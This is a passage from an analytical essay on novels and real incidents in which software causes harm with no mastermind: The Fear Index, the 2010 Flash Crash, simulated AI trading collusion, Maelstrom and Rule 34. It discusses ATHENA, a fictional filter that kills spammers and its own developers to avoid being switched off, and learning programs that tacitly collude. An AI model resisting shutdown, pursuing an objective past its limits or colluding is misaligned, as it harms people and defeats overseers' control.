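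Some readers treat VIXAL as the villain, giving it the resentment that the creature needs if the story is to frighten. As the climax approached, the *Commonweal* reviewer was reminded of the astronaut in *2001* asking HAL to open the pod doors. The lift scenes encourage this reading. The lift kills Rajamani when he threatens to go to the authorities, and it later comes down on Hoffmann, who escapes. Orthofer calls the lift-shaft death the most tired cliché of this kind of novel. It may be, but a thriller has trouble doing without something of the sort. A program with the wrong objective could bankrupt people by arithmetic, but to get Hoffmann creeping downstairs at four in the morning, Harris needed a presence in the house that seemed to want something.

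Nitzan and Bichler propose a third author, capital. In their view, owners try less to be rich than to grow richer faster than other owners, and this pressure leaves people like Hoffmann as "puppets on a chain". VIXAL is only the latest device for obeying that pressure. In the bottom row of the illustrative table, the clients lose money and the score improves. Investors judge human managers in much the same way, though the rule looks absurd as an instruction to a computer. A manager who earns 8 per cent while rivals earn 12 may lose clients, and one who loses 2 per cent while everybody else loses 20 can expect new ones.

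This reading explains much that the other two leave out. It explains why the clients watch the program make bets that none of them can justify and then invest more money. It also explains why Quarry, at the end, lets VIXAL run the company and gives it, in a phrase Orthofer enjoyed, "the slightest bow of obeisance". He does so willingly because the program has just made a fortune.

This reading is weaker on the Darwin book, the boots and the lift, which no theory of investment requires. The talk of puppets also goes too far, since both men made choices: Hoffmann typed "OK", and Quarry got rid of the risk officer whose job was to tell him when to stop. Capital also starts to sound like another villain with a plan, but the book shows clients, managers and programs each pursuing a higher return. Seen that way, capital is hardly an author at all, which makes it the most useful of the three candidates,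 because the harm in the trading half is close to a diffuse failure.

### Whether the Frankenstein story leaves readers powerless

Langley thinks today's markets are monstrous, but he finds it disempowering to think of them as "Frankenstein finance", because a reader who believes the monster has escaped sees nothing left to do. He would rather people learned how finance works in detail, from the cables to the calculations, because the details show how fragile and changeable it is and give people something to argue about.

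The reviewers only partly support him. *Commonweal* said the book leaves a reader "none the more secure", and in The Washington Times (2012), Claire Hopley found its vision of a society run by computers easy to accept. Orthofer, however, called the novel reassuring because its ending was so implausible, and he expected readers to smile and toss it aside. Three reviewers can't represent the public, but a reader who despairs and a reader who stops believing the story would probably both do nothing about automated trading.

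Harris shared some of the hopelessness. He told NPR that he didn't think we would see the machines' dominance coming until it was too late, and that no world leader seemed to have a grip on the markets.

For most of its length, his novel is more practical than that. It includes the kind of detail Langley asks for, such as what a short is, how a hedge works and who has to approve a large trade. It also shows several people with a chance to intervene. Hoffmann could have asked about Procter & Gamble before he went to bed, and the clients could have kept their money. The ending weakens this, because VIXAL survives the fire on computers that nobody can find, which makes it seem that none of those chances mattered.

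Langley is therefore right about the last chapters and too harsh on the rest. Rajamani's threat to report the fund to the authorities is the most promising thing anyone tries. He would have needed only to make a telephone call, but Harris has him fall down a lift shaft before he can.

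## The 2010 Flash Crash and the search for someone to blame

In Harris's novel, VIXAL-4 makes its fortune from a real event, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down. Two American regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary. The main program in the report was far simpler than VIXAL, and its owner wasn't betting on a crash.

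### A sale that ignored the price

The owner was a mutual fund company that wanted to hedge its large holding of shares. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts each worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500 index. Sellers of these contracts gain when the index falls. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The regulators didn't name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that news reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Overland Park, Kansas.

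It was a bad day for a big sale. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and the VIX had risen by 22.5 per cent since the morning. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule makes some sense, because a busy market can usually absorb a larger sale. But volume is only a rough guide to the number of willing buyers, and on 6 May trading was heavy even though buyers were scarce. In an earlier sale, the company had used both human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

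The regulators' staff reconstructed what happened next:

1. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long, were probably the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts.
2. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of these to reduce their risk. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, a third of the market's volume, and the price fell by about 3 per cent.
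3. With few other buyers about, they began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds, starting at 2.45 and 13 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent.
4. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had begun to return. The price steadied and then climbed.

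### How selling could speed up selling

The economist Donald Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, identified a feedback loop in this account. The first sales raised trading volume, which led the program to sell faster.

The strength of the loop depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself and each time a fast trader passes the contract on. A minute later, the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts in response. If *m* is 5, each sale leads to 0.45 of a further sale, then to about 0.2 of another, and so on. The program settles at about 1.8 times the speed it would have reached if its sales hadn't raised volume, since the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.09*m*). Once *m* passes 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the program keeps accelerating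 until it runs out of contracts or somebody stops the market.

The report's figures don't give a value for *m*, but they show that trading volume can far exceed real demand, since 27,000 contracts were traded for a net gain of 200.

### Shares for a penny

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2.45, just as the first was ending. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a violent price movement. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading but offered worse terms, and many withdrew altogether.

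Market makers that withdrew often still had a duty to quote a price for buying and a price for selling. They met it with "stub quotes", prices so far from the market that nobody was expected to trade at them. But an order to sell at the market price takes the best bid available, and for some shares that was now a penny. Other shares traded at $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but they let smaller losses stand, such as that of a small investor whose automatic order had sold a share at half its value.

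Each firm was prudent to pause, but together the pauses removed the buyers from the market. The five-second pause in Chicago brought buyers back because it stopped everyone at once, so sellers couldn't keep selling while buyers were thinking. The SEC soon introduced a similar rule for individual shares, at first as a trial. It halted trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, whether the cause was a fund manager, a fault or a crook.

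### How much did the big sale matter?

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, rejected the emphasis on the sale. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. Waddell & Reed made a similar defence, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The firm said it believed it was one of about 250 trading E-minis during the fall, and that the market normally absorbed sales of that size easily.

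Both companies had an obvious interest in this argument. A day's volume is also a poor measure of the sale's size, because it includes all those contracts that fast traders passed to each other. The sale was enormous compared with the orders waiting to be filled. The 5 per cent figure seems harder to reconcile with the official account, because the program was supposed to be selling at 9 per cent. But it may have been using the previous minute's volume. If trading doubles from one minute to the next, 9 per cent of the old volume is 4.5 per cent of the new.

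The exchange's best point is that the program sold more than twice as fast while the price was recovering as it had while the price was falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes after it. A sale of that size and speed could not have caused the crash without the shortage of buyers that came before it.

In a June 2010 survey that Kirilenko and colleagues cite in their slides, more than 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers blamed computers and high-frequency trading. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently on the day of the crash. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding little,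 and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. They then compared how these traders' holdings changed, second by second, as prices moved.

The fast traders' trading pattern during the fall was statistically much the same as on the three days before. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they were not going to absorb a sale of 75,000. The slower intermediaries, whom the paper calls market makers, did change their pattern.

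This shows that the fast traders didn't panic, but they did profit at the expense of anyone slower to update an offer, on quiet days as well as on 6 May. Kirilenko and his colleagues found that they were good at selling just before a price dropped. On the three ordinary days they made about a third of the sales in which the seller accepted a waiting buyer's offer, but 55 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts before a price fell. The paper isn't an independent check on the regulators, though, since all four authors had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on an early version of their analysis.

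*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, looks instead at the links between markets. Investors can trade the S&P 500 through E-minis in Chicago or through funds and shares on many exchanges elsewhere. Arbitrageurs connect these markets by buying where the price is low and selling where it is high. While they do, a large seller in Chicago is in effect selling to buyers everywhere. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. Menkveld and Yueshen report in INSEAD Knowledge that share prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to show the mismatch were the first to collapse.

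This seems to conflict with the official report, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares through normal trading. Both accounts could be right if arbitrage first carried the selling pressure to other markets and then failed when prices moved too fast. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the evidence for any other single cause is not much stronger.

### The trader in Hounslow

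Almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old who traded E-minis from his home in Hounslow, west London. The American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand.

Sarao explained his methods in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016). One program typically placed five large sell orders slightly above the lowest asking price. Other traders could see these orders and might expect heavy selling. Whenever the market price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but almost never traded. If the price dipped, Sarao could buy cheaply and cancel the sell orders. A second program kept an order from trading by adding one contract to it whenever someone joined the queue behind it, which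 sent the whole order to the back.

He admitted making at least $12.9 million from these and other tricks between 2009 and 2014. On 6 May 2010 he switched on the first program about 14 times. While it ran, its orders averaged more than 20 per cent of all sell orders in the book.

The plea agreement doesn't describe this large false supply as the cause of the crash. The civil case went further, though cautiously. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his orders put almost $200 million of pressure on the price for over two hours and contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which in turn contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The authorities didn't estimate how much he contributed. Sarao admitted the allegations in the complaint when he settled with the CFTC (2016), so he accepted that he had played a part.

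The strongest evidence against treating Sarao as the main cause is that he used the first program on the two days before the crash and activated it more than 3,600 times in all, but there was only one Flash Crash. His orders also hardly ever traded, whereas the fund company sold $4.1 billion of contracts. Researchers who examined the entire E-mini order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded, thought it highly unlikely that his could have caused the crash. The number of harmless days doesn't clear Sarao completely, because the same orders may do more damage when the market is already fragile. But it does suggest that anyone who wanted to prevent another crash should have looked at what made the market fragile.

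In response to the charges, the exchange said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that its futures market did not cause the crash (CME Group, 2015). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a joint report whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures.

Sarao faced charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in a London jail and helped prosecutors catch other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He certainly placed the fake orders deliberately, but he meant them to make small dips that he could trade on, and nothing in the plea agreement suggests that he wanted the market to collapse. The Morris ruling had depended on damage that a worm actually did, whereas Sarao's crime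 was complete as soon as he placed an order he meant to cancel, so the criminal court never had to decide what caused the crash.

### One crash and several culprits

On the day the joint report came out, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Without using the term, he described a diffuse failure involving the bad news from Europe, the lack of buyers, the big automated sale and the links between markets.

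Trade journalists found a culprit in the same report. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the selling program, with some irony, "the face of evil behind the crash". Its columnist admitted disappointment that the regulators could trace everything to one trade. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, observed that the consensus had been wrong, because the trouble had started with an ordinary fund manager using an unsophisticated program, not with "nefarious plots by high-frequency traders". Both columns simplified the report, in which the regulators had described a market already short of buyers before the sale began.

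Sarao then gave the press a person to blame. When he pleaded guilty, DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016) said that his spoofing "triggered" the crash. The British radio station LBC went further when he was sentenced, saying in its headline that he "caused" it (*'Hound of Hounslow' trader Navinder Sarao, who caused 2010 flash crash, spared jail* (2020)). Its report placed him in a bedroom at his parents' house, which makes a much better story than a Kansas fund company hedging its portfolio. Other reporters were more careful, and BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* called his share in the crash a matter of "considerable debate".

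Professionals also disagree about such events. The sociologist Robert Seyfert, in *Bugs, predations or manipulations?* (2016), argues that people who deal with high-frequency trading interpret it in incompatible ways. A strange burst of orders may look like a programming error to one of them, an attack on slower traders to another and an illegal deception to a third. On 6 May, the 9 per cent rule resembled a bug, the fast traders' timing resembled predation, and Sarao's fake orders were manipulation. None of these terms describes the firms that paused their systems for good reasons and so left a share with no buyer above a penny.

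### Programs that learn to collude

People chose the 9 per cent rule and the trick of the moving sell orders, but more recent research concerns trading programs that work out harmful strategies for themselves. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put such programs in a simulated market, along with traders who bought and sold at random and a market maker who set the price. Each program received the asset's value, chose how much to trade, and learned from its profits by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, and made higher profits as a result.

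A hypothetical example shows why two trading programs can earn more if both limit their buying. A share is worth $112 but trades at $100, and both programs have this information. Every thousand shares either one buys raises the price for both by $1.

| Shares bought (illustrative figures) | Price | First program's profit | Second program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
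| 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 and 3,000 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Both programs do better when each buys 3,000, but either would do even better by buying 4,000 while the other holds back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the programs still ended up holding back.

The first works when there is little random trading, so each program can infer from the price what the other did. If the price is $107 instead of $106, a program can punish the other by buying 4,000 for the next several rounds. The program that cheated gains $2,000 once, then loses $2,000 in every round of punishment. Programs that learn this pattern behave much like a disciplined cartel, without any concept of what a cartel is.

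The second, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", appears when random trading is heavy and the price reveals little. A simple learning program might keep an estimate of what each size of order earns, and update it by adding 90 per cent of the old estimate to 10 per cent of the latest result. Suppose the estimates are $20,000 for the large order and $18,000 for the small one. One unlucky trade loses $20,000, and the estimate for the large order falls to $16,000. The program now chooses the small order and may hardly ever try the large one again, so the low estimate goes uncorrected. A lucky result does no lasting damage, because the program keeps placing that order and later results correct the estimate. If both programs learn in this lopsided way, both trade cautiously and earn more as a result.

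This collusion costs other investors money. In the table, it leaves the price at $106 instead of $108 when the share is worth $112, so anyone who sells gets less and the price is less informative about the company. The evidence comes from a simulation with fairly simple learning programs, and it doesn't establish that real trading firms' software behaves this way. That would be hard to check, because the firms keep their programs secret and a cautious order looks like any other. Laws against price-fixing are also little help, because they generally depend on an agreement between competitors, and an investigator who read every email at both firms might find only that each firm's programmers had asked for a profit.

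## Two novels with no mastermind behind the code

A thriller would end poorly if its investigator found only that everyone wanted a profit. Two science fiction novels take a similar risk. In Peter Watts's *Maelstrom* (2001), programs evolve on the internet until a swarm of them is spreading a dangerous legend. In Charles Stross's *Rule 34* (2011), a system called ATHENA, built to reduce spam, starts getting spammers killed. People do terrible things in both books, but unlike Sobol in *Daemon*, none of them planned what the software does. The two novels show what a writer can put in a mastermind's place, and what the story loses without one.

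### Code that has forgotten its purpose

*Maelstrom* is the sequel to *Starfish* (1999), in which people called rifters run power stations on the Pacific floor. The SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* explains that their masters on land have altered their bodies for the deep sea and damaged their minds to control their behavior. When *Maelstrom* opens, a nuclear explosion at one of the stations has caused a tidal wave that devastated the west coast of North America. Lenie Clarke, a surviving rifter, walks ashore. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *MAELSTROM*, she wants revenge for everything people have done to her, especially the sexual abuse she remembers from her father. She also carries Behemoth, a microbe from the sea floor that could take over the planet.

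Maelstrom is the novel's name for what the internet has become. In a blog post, *Another Step Towards the Maelstrom*, Watts (2007) recalled that it filled with predators and parasites "after we gave genes to spambots and let them breed at 50 generations/sec". One chapter (Entertrained, *Maelstrom / Volvox*) follows a program that the narrator calls 94, after its size in megabytes. Its distant ancestor had a name, "something cute like Jerusalem or Whiptail", and presumably an author. (Jerusalem was a real virus of the 1980s.) The ancestor also had a purpose, but the code has rewritten itself so often that the purpose is gone. 94 still evolves, because evolution requires only variation, copying and selection.

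Variation comes from accidents and exchanges. When 94 meets a relative in the computer's memory, each overwrites parts of the other with random excerpts of its own code, so both gain some routines and lose others. These exchanges are not directed towards better code, and most random changes to a program break it, as probably happened to the Xerox worm. But copying takes few resources in *Maelstrom*. If 999 changes in every 1,000 were fatal, a program with a million altered descendants would still have a thousand that ran.

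94 searches the memory for space to copy itself and finds a gap of about 400 megabytes, enough for four copies. It has finished three when the relative interrupts it. The narrator says that things have been fairly quiet during the 68 generations since 94's line last became a new species, which at fifty generations a second is less than a second and a half.

Selection begins when a program sixteen times 94's size erases the relative and then attacks 94. 94 sends out a false image of itself as a decoy, but a virus it picked up in the recent exchange has lodged at an important branch in its code. The decoy fails, and the larger program overwrites part of 94. A program with a better decoy or fewer viruses would have left more copies, which would have inherited its advantages. After enough generations, the survivors are good at hiding, fighting and finding room, though nobody designed them to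 be.

### Why a swarm would spread a legend

During the novel, some of this wildlife begins to carry stories about Lenie Clarke. The Urubos catalogue's synopsis of *Maelstrom* describes a "colonial superorganism" that manipulates the real world in her name "for reasons no human programmed". The chapter about 94 belongs to a sequence called "Volvox", named after an alga whose cells live in colonies.

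Selection can explain this even if the swarm has no interest in Clarke. Suppose that one program in a million has picked up text containing her name, and that these programs leave 10 per cent more copies than the others in each generation because refugees want news of her. After about 145 generations, programs with her name would be as common as those without it. That would take three seconds at Maelstrom's usual speed, or six days if each generation had to wait an hour for somebody to read the message and pass it on.

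The stories also compete. An accurate report might say that a sick, angry woman is walking inland to find her father, while another story might call her a saviour whom the authorities are trying to silence. If refugees forward the second more often, it will crowd out the first, whether or not it is true. Clarke becomes a symbol of protest without ever setting out to lead anyone. Victoria Strauss, reviewing the novel for The SF Site, calls her a "Meltdown Madonna".

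The swarm has a goal by the same test that shows a thermostat to be goal-directed. If officials deleted every message that called Clarke a saviour, versions that called her a martyr would survive and multiply, and the legend would recover. No program in the swarm needs a plan for Clarke, or even a record of why her name was useful, though an outside observer would naturally suspect a clever propagandist. Most of the programs without her name have disappeared, and that alone makes the rest look as though they were working for her.

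In the 2007 post, Watts distinguished this from the behaviour of real bots, the programs that criminals use to control other people's computers. Some had begun to repair the security holes they had entered through, to keep rivals out. Programmers had designed this behaviour, though it looks like the work of evolution. He compared such bots to ornamental goldfish with three tails, which reproduce only because people like how they look.

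Watts argued that once a bot carries its own genes, the hacker no longer decides which versions survive. If a program spends half its time sending advertisements and half copying itself, a mutant that has lost the advertising routine can copy itself all the time and might leave twice as many descendants in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, the mutants would outnumber the others by about a million to one after twenty generations. He thought this was probably why nobody had put genes into bots.

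A program that evolves will almost certainly depart from its author's purpose, because evolution keeps any accidental change that helps the program multiply. In *Daemon*, the existence of a mastermind explains why the software is so well suited to what it does. Evolution can explain this too, but it isn't a person who can be arrested or questioned about a motive.

### The people behind Lenie Clarke

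*Maelstrom* has plenty of human wrongdoers. Watts (2001) introduces Patricia Rowan near the beginning, as thousands of remote-controlled machines search the coast for bodies before cholera and typhus can spread. She has accepted a massacre to contain Behemoth, and reflects that millions of deaths are preferable to the alternative and that "Saving the world had come with a price tag attached." Rowan plainly knows what caused the explosion, although Publishers Weekly says no one does. The authorities later burn whatever Clarke touches.

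Clarke crosses a ruined continent to punish her father for abusing her, but her memories of the abuse turn out to be false, implanted by her employers. John Burns of The Georgia Straight calls this twist "false-memory syndrome volume 2.0".

Some characters in Watts's novel deliberately wrote Clarke's past. They didn't write her legend, which works against them by winning sympathizers for the woman they want to stop. Rowan isn't a simple villain. If Behemoth really would end life on land, her calculations might be right, which makes her much harder to hate than Suarez's Major.

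### A fugitive, a detective and a pattern

The suspense comes partly from the chase. Achilles Desjardins, who works for a disaster-response agency, traces Behemoth to the station where Clarke worked and finds that the microbe is spreading along her route. Publishers Weekly adds that Maelstrom influences how both Clarke and the microbe move. A detective in an ordinary thriller would now look for the person directing them. Readers who know about 94 have reason to think Desjardins is looking for somebody who doesn't exist, and can worry about how much time he will waste.

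The chapter about 94 is exciting simply as a scene of a small animal trying to escape a large one. Watts makes it exciting by writing as if the code had feelings. He calls 94's relative its "lover", and the "final kiss" that 94 leaves it is a time stamp. Readers need to know that there is no love involved to get the joke, but the language also gives them someone to worry about. Shaun Green of SF Crowsnest, reviewing the next book in the series, enjoyed the network's monsters for their "sub-sentient malice". Although nothing in 94's chapter bears anyone a grudge, a reader can apparently take in the whole explanation and still see the code as a villain.

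Watts reprints both praise and criticism of the novel on *Blurbs & Pull Quotes*, a page of his website. The New York Times saw little reason for hope in the future he imagines but called the novel "exhilarating instead of depressing". Spider Robinson, who had thought Brunner's antagonists were cardboard, admired the complexity of Watts's characters. Graham Sleight praised the novel highly but thought it "flickers between its storylines too often for comfort" and found some characters difficult to tell apart on a first reading. Booksforabuck.com found the characters difficult to identify with, and Strauss thought too much happened too quickly at the end.

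Some of this may result from leaving out a mastermind. A harm with many causes needs many viewpoints, and there is no culprit whose confession could tie them together. But other problems come from the book being a sequel. Norman Spinrad complained that nearly the first third was weighed down with a recapitulation of *Starfish*.

### ATHENA and the spammers

*Rule 34* looks more like a conventional crime novel. Its title comes from an internet joke that if something exists, there is pornography of it. Detective Inspector Liz Kavanaugh leads the Edinburgh police unit that deals with the odder things people do online. The case begins with a dead spammer attached to a colonic irrigation machine that once belonged to the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. Other spammers are dying in equally peculiar accidents.

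The political scientist Henry Farrell describes the culprit, ATHENA, as "a spam filter run amok" (Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*). ATHENA identifies the people behind spam and online fraud, then finds ways to encourage others to get rid of them. The filter in the first part of this history only counted words. To explain how a filter could become so capable, the novelist Rudy Rucker points to a contest between spam programs and filters (Rucker (2013), in *Charles Stross's RULE 34*). In Stross's future, AI programs write spam meant to pass for a real person's writing, and the filters have to improve to catch it.

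This would lead from an inbox to a murder in four steps:

1. To recognize a fake person, a filter needs a good model of how real people write.
2. A model that predicts what people will write can also help to predict what they will do.
3. Someone gives the filter ways to act on people, such as sending messages or changing what they see online.
4. The filter compares its options. Blocking a message removes one piece of spam, whereas stopping a spammer who sends a million a day removes them all.

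If ATHENA's objective counts only spam, killing spammers scores very well because it stops them from sending any. Its designers probably wouldn't have thought to specify that a spam filter mustn't kill anybody. VIXAL's objective in *The Fear Index* has a similar gap.

### Murder by coincidence

Farrell says that ATHENA manipulates cues and encourages paranoia in people who are already unstable. So some of the people it uses are killers in the usual sense, while others only do something ordinary at the wrong moment.

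In a hypothetical case, a spammer with a weak heart lives on the fourth floor. He has missed two doses of his pills because the pharmacy's computer sent them to the wrong branch. A maintenance program moves the lift's service to Tuesday, and that day a courier rings and asks him to come down and sign for a parcel, so he has to take the stairs. The engineer, the pharmacist and the courier don't know one another, and on most such days the man would only arrive downstairs out of breath. But if each such day has a one in a hundred chance of killing him, and ATHENA arranges 200 of them, the chance that he dies on one of them is about 87 per cent.

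ATHENA needs much less foresight than Sobol did, because it is still running and can monitor the results and try again. Its failed attempts also leave nothing to investigate, since a man who takes the stairs safely has no reason to call the police about the lift. Sobol's recruits knew they were killing for a reward, but the courier here would be horrified to learn what he had done.

In 2012, Farrell doubted that anyone would achieve manipulation this precise, though he didn't think the book was meant as a prediction. Software has since become far better at modelling what people say and how to persuade them, but arranging a death from unconnected accidents is still much harder. The novel's simpler tricks were realistic from the start. In one passage, a program called Junkbot surrounds its victim with invented people, who approach him in several separate conversations because a single approach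 would make him suspicious. Rucker had just encountered a similar trick. Messages from several different addresses invited him to give a well-paid talk in London, and he believed them until they asked for $1,400 for a work permit.

A commenter on Farrell's post named Matt compared the deaths ATHENA causes to coupons from the American chain Target. Target could tell from purchases that a customer was pregnant, but customers disliked getting coupons that showed it knew. When Target mixed coupons for baby products with random ones, customers assumed they had come by chance and used them. Matt thought the deaths work for the same reason.

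### A program with a borrowed self

In Stross's novel, researchers have little reason to build a humanlike self, because grants go to useful applications. In a line Rucker quotes, a character says, "We're not very interested in reinventing human consciousness in a box." The novel's thinking machines are designed to "project the seat of their identity" onto the person they serve. A calendar program built this way would have aims, but it would identify you as the self they concerned, so it would treat your missed train as its own.

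Farrell says that ATHENA isn't self-aware in the usual sense. He adds that the novel gives reason to doubt that people are either, since its characters often invent reasons for decisions that less conscious parts of their brains have already made. But by the end of his essay he describes "an AI coming to its own, decidedly unorthodox form of consciousness", and Rucker notices that near the end Stross "can't resist" putting the reader inside a program's stream of consciousness. ATHENA is therefore a doubtful example of mindless software. It clearly has no human personality, but it can steer one stranger into killing another, which seems to require a good understanding of both people.

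ATHENA's lack of a self also affects how the story is told. For most of the book, the villain appears to be one of the main characters, a psychopathic criminal called the Toymaker. Farrell, who admits he may be misreading the last pages, thinks ATHENA has been narrating the whole novel and is trying to free itself from an identity that has become stifling. Another commenter, Latro, suggests that the Toymaker's chapters come from ATHENA's imitation of him, which it discards once he has served his purpose. Stross writes the novel in the second person, which would suit a machine that places its identity in other people.

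If these readings are right, Stross has removed the mastermind but kept a villain's voice as a disguise. The killer's thoughts are still menacing, but he isn't responsible for the plot.

### Who is to blame for ATHENA

The researchers bear the most obvious share of the responsibility, because they gave a system an aim and the means to act on people without limiting what it could do. The system may also attack them. Latro explains that ATHENA kills its own developers because they might switch it off, and a spam filter that is off can't reduce spam. ATHENA would not need to fear death to do this, only to compare how much spam there would be with and without it.

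They didn't create the demand for it, however. Word to the Wise's *Rule 34* quotes a passage from the novel that blames an internet funded by advertising, and governments that let the free market do as it liked so long as "the sharp bits were directed outwards". The spammers, the people who act on their paranoia and the police also play a part. Farrell observes that the police unwittingly become an arm of the algorithms, presumably because their job is to solve the cases that further ATHENA's goals.

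This is nearly a diffuse failure, but the researchers built one particular system, and someone could have kept it from acting outside an inbox. In *Maelstrom* it would be hard to say whom to stop, since the code can no longer be traced to an author and Watts's "we" covers everybody who let the bots reproduce.

In the last sentence of *Rule 34*, the program gets down to the task of "fighting crime", a much larger objective than reducing spam and one that Farrell expects it to interpret as broadly as possible. In the discussion under the essay, Stross pointed out that crime is partly socially defined and varies between times and places. A program would have to get its definition from somewhere, and people who were law-abiding under one definition might be targets under the next.

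### A detective with the wrong suspects

The reader follows Kavanaugh as she tries to explain the odd accidents. Stross said he had been thinking about the limits of criminology, in which researchers learn about criminals from the ones who got caught and so know little about competent criminals or future crimes. ATHENA falls into both categories. A detective who looks for people who hated the dead men will find many suspects, because everybody hates spammers, but none of them will have arranged the accidents.

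Matt found the book convincing and was pleased that it could "surprise me without violating my sense of the plausible". Farrell thought it one of the best science fiction novels of its year. Readers commenting on his post disagreed about the ending. Brainz was confused by it and thought ATHENA had fixed on the Toymaker because he was both a target and a tool. JamesH called the conclusion unjustifiable because he could not see why a system that works against people like the Toymaker would model itself on one.

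Brainz's suggestion is a fair answer, since a program can imitate someone in order to use him, without approving of him. But JamesH's complaint points to something crime novels usually provide, a murderer's motive that readers can go back and check against the clues. With ATHENA, they have to guess the objective and then the calculation, and even an attentive reader may not be sure whose voice he has been listening to.

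## What the cases share and where they differ

*Daemon* reveals within a few pages who is responsible, but *Rule 34* may leave readers unsure even at the end. The five stories also differ in whether the program does what its maker wanted.

| Program | Maker | Purpose | Awareness | Departure | Who gets the blame | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haflinger's last worm (*The Shockwave Rider*) | Nick Haflinger | Publish official secrets | None | None | The officials it exposes | The country votes, and the worm stays |
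| The Daemon (*Daemon*, *Freedom™*) | Matthew Sobol, who is dead | Force the start of a new society | None | Hardly any | Sobol, then the Major and his employers | Its members build the new society |
| VIXAL-4 (*The Fear Index*) | Alexander Hoffmann | Profit from other people's fear | None needed to trade, otherwise doubtful | Drops its hedges and apparently torments Hoffmann | Hoffmann, VIXAL or capital, depending on the reader | It trades on after the fire |
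| The swarm (*Maelstrom*) | Forgotten programmers | None left | None | Complete, many generations ago | Nobody in particular | It is still loose in the next book |
| ATHENA (*Rule 34*) | Researchers | Reduce spam | No human self, otherwise doubtful | Gets spammers killed | The Toymaker at first, then the researchers | It moves on to fighting crime |

All five fictional programs are still running when their stories end. The real incidents ended much sooner. Shoch and Hupp halted their worms with one packet, most computers were free of the Morris worm within three days, and the fall in E-minis ended after a five-second trading pause. Novelists have a reason to keep their programs running, since a program that somebody can switch off isn't much of a threat. But these endings may leave readers thinking that nobody can stop mindless software once it is loose.

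### Taking away the intention

We can find out how much a harm depends on someone's intention by removing the intention and seeing whether the harm still happens. We can imagine a maker who still writes the same general kind of software but wishes nobody ill.

If Sobol had meant no harm, the killings in *Daemon* would not happen. He would have left no traps for Pavlos and Singh and no orders for his recruits, and his scripts would have gone on running online games. A little of the danger would remain. In the scenes that Suarez cut, the Daemon's errors strand its followers, and similar errors could hurt people even if Sobol had built it for a harmless purpose such as delivering groceries.

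Haflinger's last worm also depends on its author. If he hadn't wanted to expose the government, its secrets would have stayed hidden, including the names of any honest undercover agents. Fluckner's worm is less clear-cut. Without his spite, nobody would have accused the Reverend Lazarus that night, but a clerk who mistyped one digit of the code while reporting a real fraud could have brought down the same church.

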